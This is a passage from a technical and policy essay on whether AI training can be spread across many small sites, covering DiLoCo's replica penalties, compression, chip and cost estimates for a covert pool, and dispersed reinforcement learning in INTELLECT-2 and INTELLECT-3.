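The usual explanation is drift, in which each learner follows its own data for many steps and the average of the resulting changes differs from the change one model would have made with all the data. In Google's experiments, these changes, called pseudo-gradients, were almost perpendicular to one another. The average of M perpendicular changes of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so with 16 learners it is only a quarter as long. To correct this, Google averaged the lengths and directions separately, which raised the text score with 16 learners from 52.7 to 54.5.

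Longer intervals between synchronisations make drift worse. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model on eight replicas. Synchronising every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised the loss by 2%, which at that size is equivalent to needing about 1.6 times as much compute. Charles and colleagues found that larger models suffer less from long intervals.

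However, drift cannot be the whole cause. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026), 64 replicas averaged their weights after every step, so they had no time to drift. The loss of a 178-million-parameter model still rose from 2.88 to 3.16. With 30 steps between exchanges, the loss was only slightly higher, at 3.21, although the two tests also used different outer optimisers.

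Part of DiLoCo's penalty arises because AdamW rescales each gradient using estimates of its typical size. In data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients before AdamW rescales the result. In DiLoCo, each replica rescales its own gradient before the averaging, and that gradient is noisier because it comes from a small share of the batch. The order matters because the rescaling is not linear. A mathematical analysis of a simpler case, *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026), also finds that several replicas produce more noise than one when the total batch size is the same. A faster link would remove the waiting and reduce the drift, but it would not remove this part of the penalty.

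### From eight replicas to 10,000

Epoch AI reads the study by Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. The study itself does not give this figure. The conversion above produces it for models with 550 million parameters when one replica with an outer optimiser is the baseline. To estimate the cost of a much larger pool, Epoch AI assumes that every further eightfold increase costs the same factor:

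f = 1.5^(log₈ R)

where R is the number of replicas. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the factor for 10,000 replicas is 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive. Charles and colleagues measured only the first of these roughly four and a half eightfold increases.

In a 2026 study, Horoi and colleagues trained with up to 128 replicas. They believed that earlier work had stopped at 16 to 20, although *DiPaCo* (2024) mentions experiments with as many as 64. They tested DiLoCo and their own method, IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the averaged update across directions so that a few do not dominate. Belilovsky and colleagues, also in 2026, kept DiLoCo's outer step and compared five inner optimisers at 178 million parameters and four of them at 512 million, with up to 96 replicas. Two of these optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, spread the noise in each replica's updates more evenly over all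 directions than AdamW does.

The table gives f for models with 512 million parameters, calculated from the losses in the two papers. The conversion from loss to f is based on ordinary training runs at 178 and 512 million parameters, between which 8.3 times as much compute lowered the loss from about 2.88 to 2.63 with AdamW. DiLoCo and IsoLoCo are each compared with one replica trained by the same method. The last column compares the best optimiser for each number of replicas with the best one for a single site.

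| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo | Best of four inner optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 96 | 2.4 | – | – | 2.4 |

For plain DiLoCo, the rule fits at eight replicas but fails badly at 64. With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863, hardly better than the 2.881 of an ordinary 178-million-parameter model trained with an eighth of the compute. At 178 million parameters and 128 replicas, the loss was 16.5% higher than in ordinary training for DiLoCo and 9.7% higher for IsoLoCo.

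With the best optimisers, the rule holds surprisingly well up to 96 replicas. Better algorithms can clearly remove much of the penalty, but it is uncertain which will work in larger models. Google tried the merging technique behind IsoLoCo and found that it did worse than simpler averaging.

These models are also tiny, and the penalty tends to shrink as models grow. A factor of 6 for 10,000 replicas could therefore be too high for a very large model or much too low for a modest one. The tests also used at most 128 replicas, about 80 times fewer than 10,000.

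### A few large sites and many small ones

Nvidia's test with two data centres and Google's test in four regions show that distance need not slow training down, but not that the same chips would train as good a model if a developer divided them among a hundred sites. With two replicas, DiLoCo matches or slightly beats ordinary training in models above about 2 billion parameters, so a test with two large sites avoids most of the loss in model quality that comes from dividing the chips.

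The main difference is how much text each replica processes per step. DeepSeek v3's batches held 63 million tokens. Eight replicas would each get almost 8 million, but 10,000 would each get only 6,300, about three passages of the length used in the small experiments. Covenant AI's participants each processed about 393,000 tokens per step. At that rate, a batch of 63 million tokens is enough for only 160 replicas.

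A developer can enlarge the batch only up to a point, because a larger batch means fewer weight updates from the same amount of text. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size roughly doubles when the number of replicas grows eightfold. Each replica's share of the batch then falls to about a quarter of its previous size, and its updates become noisier.

A site with few chips can also take a long time to process its share of the work, which delays all the others if they run in lockstep. Small sites have less memory too, which may limit the size of the model.

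### Loss from compression

Moderate compression can do almost no harm. In a Google test with a 2-billion-parameter model, sending pseudo-gradients in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%. Using 2 bits raised it by 32%, which ruined the model. SparseLoCo can use 2 bits without such damage, probably because it keeps a buffer of unsent values.

The effect of compression also depends on the other settings. Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on a model with 512 million parameters, using 8, 16 and 32 replicas. When the replicas synchronised every 15 steps and sent about 3% of the values, the loss was lower than with DiLoCo's full messages, even with 32 replicas (2.77 against 2.82). With 100 steps between exchanges and the same level of compression, eight replicas reached a loss of 2.96, compared with 2.87 for DiLoCo. That gap corresponds to roughly twice the compute. But in a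 longer run with 250 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo again did better than DiLoCo.

A developer can't work out the total penalty by multiplying together the best result for each technique. Infrequent exchanges, heavy compression and many replicas may do more damage together than separately, or one technique may offset the harm from another, as SparseLoCo's buffer seems to do.

### Models too small for their compute

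With data parallelism, every site must hold a full copy of the model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. A pool can add sites and train for longer, but beyond a certain point a small model gains little from extra text.

The Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to a large set of training runs in 2022, makes it possible to estimate the waste:

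L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is the error that no model can remove, the second falls as the model grows, and the third as the amount of text grows.

Suppose a pool can perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but its sites can hold a model of at most 10 billion parameters. By the rule C = 6 × N × D, the pool can train that model on 16.7 trillion tokens:

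L = 1.69 + 0.162 + 0.082 ≈ 1.933

Without the memory limit, the formula's best choice would be a 41-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.911. The pool's loss of 1.933 is only slightly higher, but a single site free to choose its model size could reach 1.933 with 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The pool therefore wastes 46% of its compute, a penalty factor of about 1.9, even if its chips are never idle and its replicas never drift apart.

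The penalty grows with the size of the run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the same 10-billion-parameter limit would multiply the compute needed by about 6, and the model would require 167 trillion tokens of text. The estimate for the smaller run, at 10²⁴ FLOP, may be too optimistic because it assumes an ideal model size of 41 billion parameters. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 91 billion, which is even further above the limit.

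Whether this penalty applies depends on how large a model each site can hold. Covenant AI's participants could each hold a model with 72 billion parameters. Splitting the model between sites removes this limit, but compressing the activations may reduce the model's quality.

### What is measured and what is not

Developers have measured the time lost to waiting in real training runs over the internet, including Covenant-72B, which had up to 20 contributors per round, and Orion-100B, which ran for two days. Measurements of the quality lost by adding replicas cover a narrower range: eight replicas in models of up to 9 billion parameters, four at 10 billion, and 64 or more only in models of about half a billion or fewer. The evidence on compression also comes mainly from small models. Google's figures for failures come from simulations, and the figures for waste from undersized models are calculated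 from a formula.

Epoch AI's factor of 6 is an extrapolation, as is any other estimate for a large model trained with hundreds of replicas. A laboratory could replace much of the guesswork with a fairly cheap experiment. It would train the same 10-billion-parameter model on the same 200 billion tokens with 1, 8, 32, 64 and 128 replicas, using the long intervals and heavy compression that slow links require. It would also train a few smaller models in the ordinary way, to convert each increase in loss into an equivalent amount of wasted compute.

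The replicas could all be in one data centre, since distance affects the speed of training but not the result of a given sequence of updates. Each of the five large runs would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so together they would use about as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI's rule predicts a factor of about 2.6 for 128 replicas. If the measured factor were much higher, even with the best optimisers, a developer with many small sites would have to combine them into fewer replicas or accept a far weaker model.

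## How many chips and sites a meaningful run would need

Better links and algorithms reduce the share of a pool's computing power that is wasted, but most pools of small sites are limited more by their number of chips.

### Ten sites of 100 chips

Take a pool of ten sites with 100 H100s each. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job reaches around 40% of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the pool performs

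10 × 100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the chips spend a tenth of their time waiting for communication, 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain. If dispersal also multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, close to what Epoch AI's rule gives for ten replicas, the pool's output is equivalent to a single-site run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4 and about one five-hundredth of the latest estimate for the largest run, GPT-6 Astra.

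Eliminating both losses would multiply the pool's useful output by only 1.7, and GPT-6 Astra's run would still be almost 290 times as large. Training for longer wouldn't help much either. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and software become outdated, and six months would give the pool 1.8 times as much compute as 100 days.

Legal thresholds are based on the number of operations a run performs, regardless of the model's quality. The pool's 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about three times the level at which MIRI's proposed ban on pretraining would begin, but less than a third of the European Union's threshold.

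The number of 100-chip sites needed for a larger run depends on how the penalty grows. Epoch AI's rule for R replicas can be written as f = R^0.195. If each site trains one replica and waits a tenth of the time, R sites can match a single-site run of

3.1 × 10²³ × R ÷ R^0.195 FLOP

in 100 days. The table compares the result with an ideal pool that loses nothing.

| Target | Approximate FLOP | Sites with no losses | Sites with both losses |
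|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 61 | 190 |
| Ceiling for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10²⁶ | 290 | 1,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 2,900 | 23,000 |

The last column is speculative, since nobody has published tests with more than 128 replicas. It also shows a bad case, because a pool with fewer, larger sites would have fewer replicas and probably lose less. For a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, the losses multiply the number of sites needed by about 8. The shortage of chips is a much bigger obstacle, because even without losses the pool would have to grow from 10 sites to 2,900, a factor of 290.

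### The largest data centre in one-megawatt pieces

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, which is the electrical capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. Matching it would take about 950 sites of 1 megawatt each.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the number of sites could plausibly be from 680 to 1,320. By November, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken Colossus 2 in electrical power, with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 still had more computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

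Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives an August estimate of 1.1 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100s), or about 1,175 per megawatt. A 1-megawatt site with such chips would therefore have more computing power than all ten sites in the first example combined. Matching Colossus 2 would take 11,000 sites with 100 H100-equivalents each.

Less efficient chips require more sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, gets 81,000 H100-equivalents out of 170 megawatts. That is about 480 per megawatt, so these chips would need roughly 2.5 times as many 1-megawatt sites for the same computing power.

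A developer could match a single training run without matching a whole data centre, which may be doing many jobs at once. At 40% of peak speed, 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly four times as many as GPT-6 Astra's run took. Matching Astra's run would take about 250 of the 1-megawatt sites with no losses, or about 1,100 with a tenth of the time lost to waiting and Epoch AI's rule for the penalty.

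No dispersed run has come near these quantities. At the minimum of eight B200s each, the 20 contributors to a full round of Covenant AI's run had 160 chips between them, few enough to fit in one room. The run is good evidence that replicas can be trained together over the internet, but it was too small to show that anyone can assemble a large quantity of chips from small sites.

The number of chips needed for a meaningful run also keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the record stood at 80,000 H100-equivalents. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 2,500 times as many as the ten-site pool has.

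### Linking a few giant sites

Articles on dispersed training often cite Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run, which would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 50 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's run. The plan relies on giant sites, so it doesn't show how to reach that scale with many small ones.

The plan is meant to get around a shortage of electricity. Few places in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts, but many gas power plants stand idle for much of the year. The plan would put data centres near 23 of these plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Together the data centres would hold about 3.7 million GPUs.

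The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange gradients after every batch. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. The time allowed for each batch follows from the length of the run:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million batches

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per batch

For the exchanges to add no more than 5% to the training time, each has to finish in about a quarter of a second. Light can cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so the difficulty is capacity rather than distance. Each link must carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times as much as a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still puts the network's cost at only $410 million, whereas the data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the servers another $150 billion.

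The plan's smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would hold about 110,000 GPUs. By Epoch AI's assumptions, it would contribute around 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so it could carry out a run larger than GPT-6 Astra's without the other 22 sites. The plan is weak evidence about a pool of hidden sites, which would have neither the chips nor the fibre. According to the same article, sites exchanging full gradients over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could synchronize a model of only 560 million parameters in under a second.

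Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several large sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts. It does not expect them to train across many small sites while they have an alternative. A single campus is simpler to run and can support training methods that need more communication.

### Are dispersed runs catching up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs of any kind was growing 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap between decentralised runs and the largest runs would shrink by a factor of 4 each year and close in about five and a half years.

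Recent runs have grown more slowly than that. Covenant AI released its model about 15 months after INTELLECT-1's run ended, and had trained it with eight times as much compute:

4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 6 × 10²² = 8

8^(12 ÷ 15) ≈ 5.3 per year

If training compute had grown 20-fold a year, a run in March 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. At the growth rate between these two runs, the decentralised projects are roughly keeping pace with the frontier, so they would never catch up.

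Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change it. One reason to still give the recent rate more weight than the long-term average is that the early projects were tiny. Multiplying a handful of chips by 20 is much easier than adding thousands of expensive chips at each step.

The frontier's growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of 4- to 6-fold a year. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI alone that suggest slower growth, roughly 48-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, or three- to fourfold a year. If that slower rate holds for the industry, dispersed runs that grow fivefold a year would narrow the gap of about 2,000-fold, but closing it would take more than a decade.

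Epoch AI's figure for the capacity of these networks may also be too high. Epoch put the effective capacity of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. But that training run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over roughly 80 days, an average of only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is around 4,000 times less than a frontier data centre.

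### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

Epoch AI uses older projects that pooled hardware from many owners to gauge how large an open network could become. Folding@home, the protein-simulation project, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, that would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of GPT-4's training run, if the network held its peak throughout and all of its compute went to training. If a more realistic 40% went to training, the total would fall to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times what the ten-site pool achieves after its losses.

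Bitcoin is a far larger network. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining infrastructure at about $30 billion, based on a capacity of 943 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion of the guesses that miners make) and a cost of $30 million per exahash per second. The same money would buy an AI site of about 1 gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Long's comparison, which used electricity, suggests that Bitcoin is equivalent to 17 gigawatts of potential AI computing, while this one, which uses money, suggests about one gigawatt. Money is the better guide to how many AI chips a similar network could attract, because AI hardware costs some 20 times as much per watt as mining hardware.

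Epoch AI infers from these two precedents that today's decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It thinks the current growth could continue for three to six years. Those figures fit a slower pace better than growth of 20-fold a year, because a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years at 20-fold and a little over five years at 5-fold.

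A decentralised project could also use hardware that already exists. In late 2025 the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of it. Many of those chips may stand idle for long periods, but Epoch AI does not expect a decentralised project to obtain more than a fraction of them.

All three are poor models for a secret pool:

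- Folding@home grew because it could ask the public for help. A pool that recruits volunteers must tell them, and everyone else, that it exists.
- Bitcoin miners and Covenant AI's contributors work for tokens whose value depends on other people knowing about the network and wanting to buy in. A secret project could pay people in some other way, but each of them would be another person who knew about it.
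- Idle chips in company data centres have owners, who can see who is using them and may have to report it. Five companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most of the spare capacity is in the hands of the firms that regulators already watch.

A secret pool would therefore have to obtain its own hardware, and its size would depend on its budget and access to chips. Colossus 2's capital cost is about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings. At that price, the ten-site pool would cost $32 million, the 190 sites that match GPT-4 in the table would cost around $600 million, and the 23,000 sites that match GPT-6 Astra would cost more than $70 billion. Small sites would probably cost more per chip than a giant campus.

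Many companies and wealthy individuals could set up ten sites. Only a large company or a state could set up hundreds, and it is hardly credible that anyone could do a full frontier run using 100-chip sites.

Obtaining the chips is a separate problem from paying for them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. However, some chips have evaded export controls. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

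At Colossus 2's cost per unit, $3 billion would pay for about 93,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days these could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before any losses, more than most 2026 Claude models took to train. The smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers, and putting them all into one hidden project would be much harder than getting them across a border. Still, a chip shortage may hold back a government less than it does start-ups and volunteers.

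### A target that gets easier to reach

If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the ten-site pool will fall from 1/500 of the largest run to 1/2,500 within a year. But if "meaningful" is defined by a fixed standard, the same pool will get closer to meeting it as training methods improve.

An older comparison suggests that the requirement falls roughly threefold a year. DeepSeek v3, released in December 2024, scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original GPT-4, with a training run about a sixth of the size. GPT-4 had come out 21 months earlier. One multiple-choice test is a narrow basis for an estimate, but Nesov's guess about the methods introduced in 2026 also came to about threefold.

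Anthropic's disclosure points to a faster decline. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier of capabilities, and many of the models below that level took far less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If a Claude model below 10²⁶ FLOP that advanced the frontier in 2026 was better than Grok 4, the compute needed for that level of performance fell at least fivefold in roughly a year.

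This comparison is also imperfect because xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than Anthropic. Part of the difference would then be due to the company rather than the year.

Newer chips also help. Suppose the same money buys a third more computing power each year. With threefold better methods, a pool bought a year later for the same money could do 3 × 1.33 ≈ 4 times as much.

The time until the ten-site pool can match a given model follows from these rates:

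years = ln(C ÷ P) ÷ ln(a)

Here C is the compute the model takes today, P is the pool's 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a is the factor by which the pool's position improves each year.

| Model to match | Threefold better methods, same chips | Threefold better methods, new chips for the same money | Fivefold better methods, same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | 3.6 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
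| One that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today | 5.7 years | 4.5 years | 3.9 years |

On these assumptions, a pool worth $32 million could match a model like GPT-6 Astra around 2031. Astra would be far behind the frontier by then, but if it had a dangerous capability in 2026, a matching model trained in 2031 would have it too. The risk would then depend on how much the world's defences had improved.

These dates could be too early for several reasons. Steady improvement over five years is an extrapolation, and some training methods may save less in a small run than in a large one. The pool's developers must also learn the methods, many of which leading companies keep to themselves. The calculation also assumes a constant penalty for dispersal, but a method that improves ordinary training may not work as well when replicas rarely communicate.

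The price of using AI is falling faster than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These prices also reflect competition and smaller models, so they are a poor measure of training needs, but their decline is consistent with a fall in those needs.

Rapid progress also gives a patient developer a reason to wait. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile training run from the cost of missing later improvements. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. A developer has a deadline T years away, and the useful work that a fixed budget buys grows in proportion to e^(gs), where s is the starting date in years from now. Training from s until the deadline produces

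e^(gs) × (T − s)

which is largest when T − s = 1 ÷ g. With methods improving threefold a year and chips by the assumed third, g is ln 4, or about 1.4, so the best run lasts roughly 0.7 years. Anyone planning to train for longer would do better to start later with better methods and chips. A small pool therefore cannot make up for its size by training for five or ten years.

Developing a model takes compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for developing the model as a whole, including experiments. A secret developer that had to discover good methods independently would need compute for experiments on top of the amounts in the tables. It would need much less for experiments if it could copy published methods.

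Publication could therefore help secret projects as well as open ones. A proposed international agreement known as Plan A would require developers to share their algorithmic advances. It assumes that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. In the discussion that backslashN started, another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

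## Whether fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and running a model need less

A pool too small to pretrain a frontier model may still be able to adapt or run one, as the existing-model view holds. There is good evidence that adapting or running a model needs little communication between sites. The number of chips needed depends on how much a developer wants to improve the model and how many copies it wants to run.

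### Learning from slightly outdated attempts

In the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, a program scores several attempts at each task, for example by checking the final answer or testing the code, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a simple version, the learning signal A for each attempt is its score S minus the average score of all attempts at the same task:

A = S − mean(S)

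Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average score is 0.25, and subtracting it from each score gives every success a signal of 0.75 and every failure a signal of −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Only the weight update requires chips to exchange gradients, so a developer can keep the update in one well-connected cluster and spread the rest of the work, including generating the model's attempts, across other sites. Epoch AI explains that generating attempts takes more chip time than calculating the gradients because it is limited by memory speed.

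If every attempt had to come from the newest weights, the scattered machines would stand idle during each update and the central cluster would stand idle in between. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by accepting attempts from a model a few versions old. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect did this with contributors around the world. One cycle went as follows:

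1. The training cluster finished a new version of the weights and sent it to relay servers, which passed it on to the contributors in pieces.
2. Contributors kept writing attempts with an older version until the new one arrived.
3. They returned their attempts and scores, and validators checked a random sample for cheating, usually within a minute.
4. The training cluster discarded groups of attempts that carried no signal. Once it had 4,096 useful attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems, it made eight weight updates.
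5. It sent out the result, by which time the contributors were already working on attempts for a later cycle.

The attempts in each batch came from weights at least two versions old. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a lag of up to four versions did not slow learning.

Almost all the traffic was model weights sent to contributors. Each contributor had to download 62 gigabytes per version, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits per second. If the 4,096 attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, all contributors together sent back only about 0.16 gigabytes of useful text per cycle.

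A slow download link puts a site at a disadvantage but does not exclude it. At 100 megabits per second, downloading the 62 gigabytes of weights takes 83 minutes. The training cluster took about 22 minutes per cycle, so the site would be nearly four versions behind when it received the weights. That delay is just within the range of the preliminary test.

### What INTELLECT-2 gained

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used more than 800 contributing nodes, by Epoch AI's count. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, so roughly 80% of the work ran on machines that never exchanged gradients. The discarded groups account for part of that share, since each took computation to write but led to no update.

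Jaghouar and colleagues compared the result with the model they had started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

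AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is less than one extra problem solved. Such small differences can arise by chance. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), another model with 32 billion parameters averaged 70.0 or 75.0 on the same test, depending on the random seed.

Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than its base model, citing later benchmarking by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They say the cause could be the decentralised procedure or weaknesses in reinforcement learning more generally.

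The second explanation is at least as plausible. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested nine models that various groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same small DeepSeek model. None of those groups used a worldwide pool of contributors, and only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across the tests. QwQ-32B was also a difficult starting point because Alibaba had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect found it less stable to train than another model built on the same pretrained weights.

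INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that a dispersed pool can keep a reinforcement-learning run going, but it does little to show that the run will improve a strong model. Training the same model with the same recipe in one cluster would show whether dispersal made the result worse, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Why INTELLECT-3 used one cluster

For its next model, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe two months of work on 512 H200s connected at 400 gigabits per second. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's finished version of that model on all six reported tests, including AIME 2024 (90.8 against 84.6) and LiveCodeBench (69.3 against 61.5).

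Neither the technical report nor the company's announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025), gives a reason for using one cluster. The training process suggests two.

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on worked examples. Like pretraining, this supervised fine-tuning exchanges gradients at every step, so it benefits from fast links. The first stage covered about 217 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, it used 6 × 12 billion × 217 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to pretrain INTELLECT-1.

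Fast links also helped during reinforcement learning. The system sent new weights to the generating machines as soon as the weights were ready, even in the middle of an attempt. When the team turned this feature off, each step took more than twice as long. A simpler reason for using one site may be that a company that can rent 512 chips in one place has little to gain from spreading them out.

The reinforcement-learning stage could probably have run at several sites. It used 60 servers with eight chips each, 16 for updating the weights and 44 for writing attempts. The 44 worked as independent servers because a more closely coordinated arrangement had stopped getting faster as the team added machines. A step took about 25 minutes. To deliver all 106 billion weights in that time, at 16 bits each, a site would need

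106 billion × 16 bits ÷ 1,500 seconds ≈ 1.1 gigabits per second

A site could manage with less if it worked with older weights. Senghaas and colleagues accepted attempts that spanned up to eight versions of the model. To correct for the age of an attempt, they compared how likely the current model and the older one were to write each token:

k = current probability ÷ old probability

The training program multiplied the token's learning signal by k, but ignored the token if k was below 0.5 or above 5. INTELLECT-3's strong results suggest that a run can succeed despite a lag of several versions, although most of its attempts may have lagged by less than the limit.

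A modest pool could have handled this project. It used 512 chips for two months, which is about a third of the chip time that ten sites with 100 chips each have in 100 days. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at about the same speed. However, the 128 chips that updated the weights needed fast links to one another, so either one site would have to be somewhat larger than the rest or the developer would have to use fewer chips for the updates.

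INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when the team stopped, so more computation would probably have improved it further. A developer with far more chips can therefore keep an advantage in post-training too.

### Dispersed reinforcement learning in 2026

In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run, and no larger public run appears to have followed in 2026. Researchers have instead worked on making the method cheaper and more reliable.

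Two systems from February 2026 update the weights in one cluster and distribute the writing of attempts. *AuroraRL* (2026) spreads the writing over several regions and cloud providers, connected by links of up to 10 gigabits per second. One machine in each region receives new weights and passes them on to the others. AuroraRL sends only the weights that have changed, which reduces the main source of traffic, and limits the lag to one version. *ECHO-2* (2026) lets the developer choose the maximum lag, and its machines pass the weights to one another. In its experiments, this cut the cost of training without reducing how well the models learned.

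*Prime Intellect*, a page by the cloud provider Nebius about its customer, describes a similar division of work. Prime Intellect runs copies of a model on every cluster available to it, then gathers their attempts in one place for training.

The software that writes attempts and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. This mismatch would arise even if one organisation owned all the sites, and Senghaas and colleagues warn that it can crash a run after several days. *Gumbel Substitution* (November 2026) proposes a way to remove the mismatch without trusting the machines that write the attempts.

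Post-training without a central cluster is less developed. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) argues that many parties should share the work of preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. It notes that current methods assume access to all the data and to a common reference model.

*ReFlow* (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning systems increasingly train on attempts from earlier versions of a model, because this keeps chips busy even within a data centre. Dispersed training needs to use such outdated attempts, so its disadvantage is smaller if single-site runs use them too.

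### Running copies at separate sites

Running a finished model is even easier to disperse, because separate copies don't exchange gradients. Once a site has downloaded the weights, it only needs to receive instructions and send back results. A server writing 10,000 tokens a second would produce about 0.3 megabits of text per second, a small fraction of what a household connection can carry.

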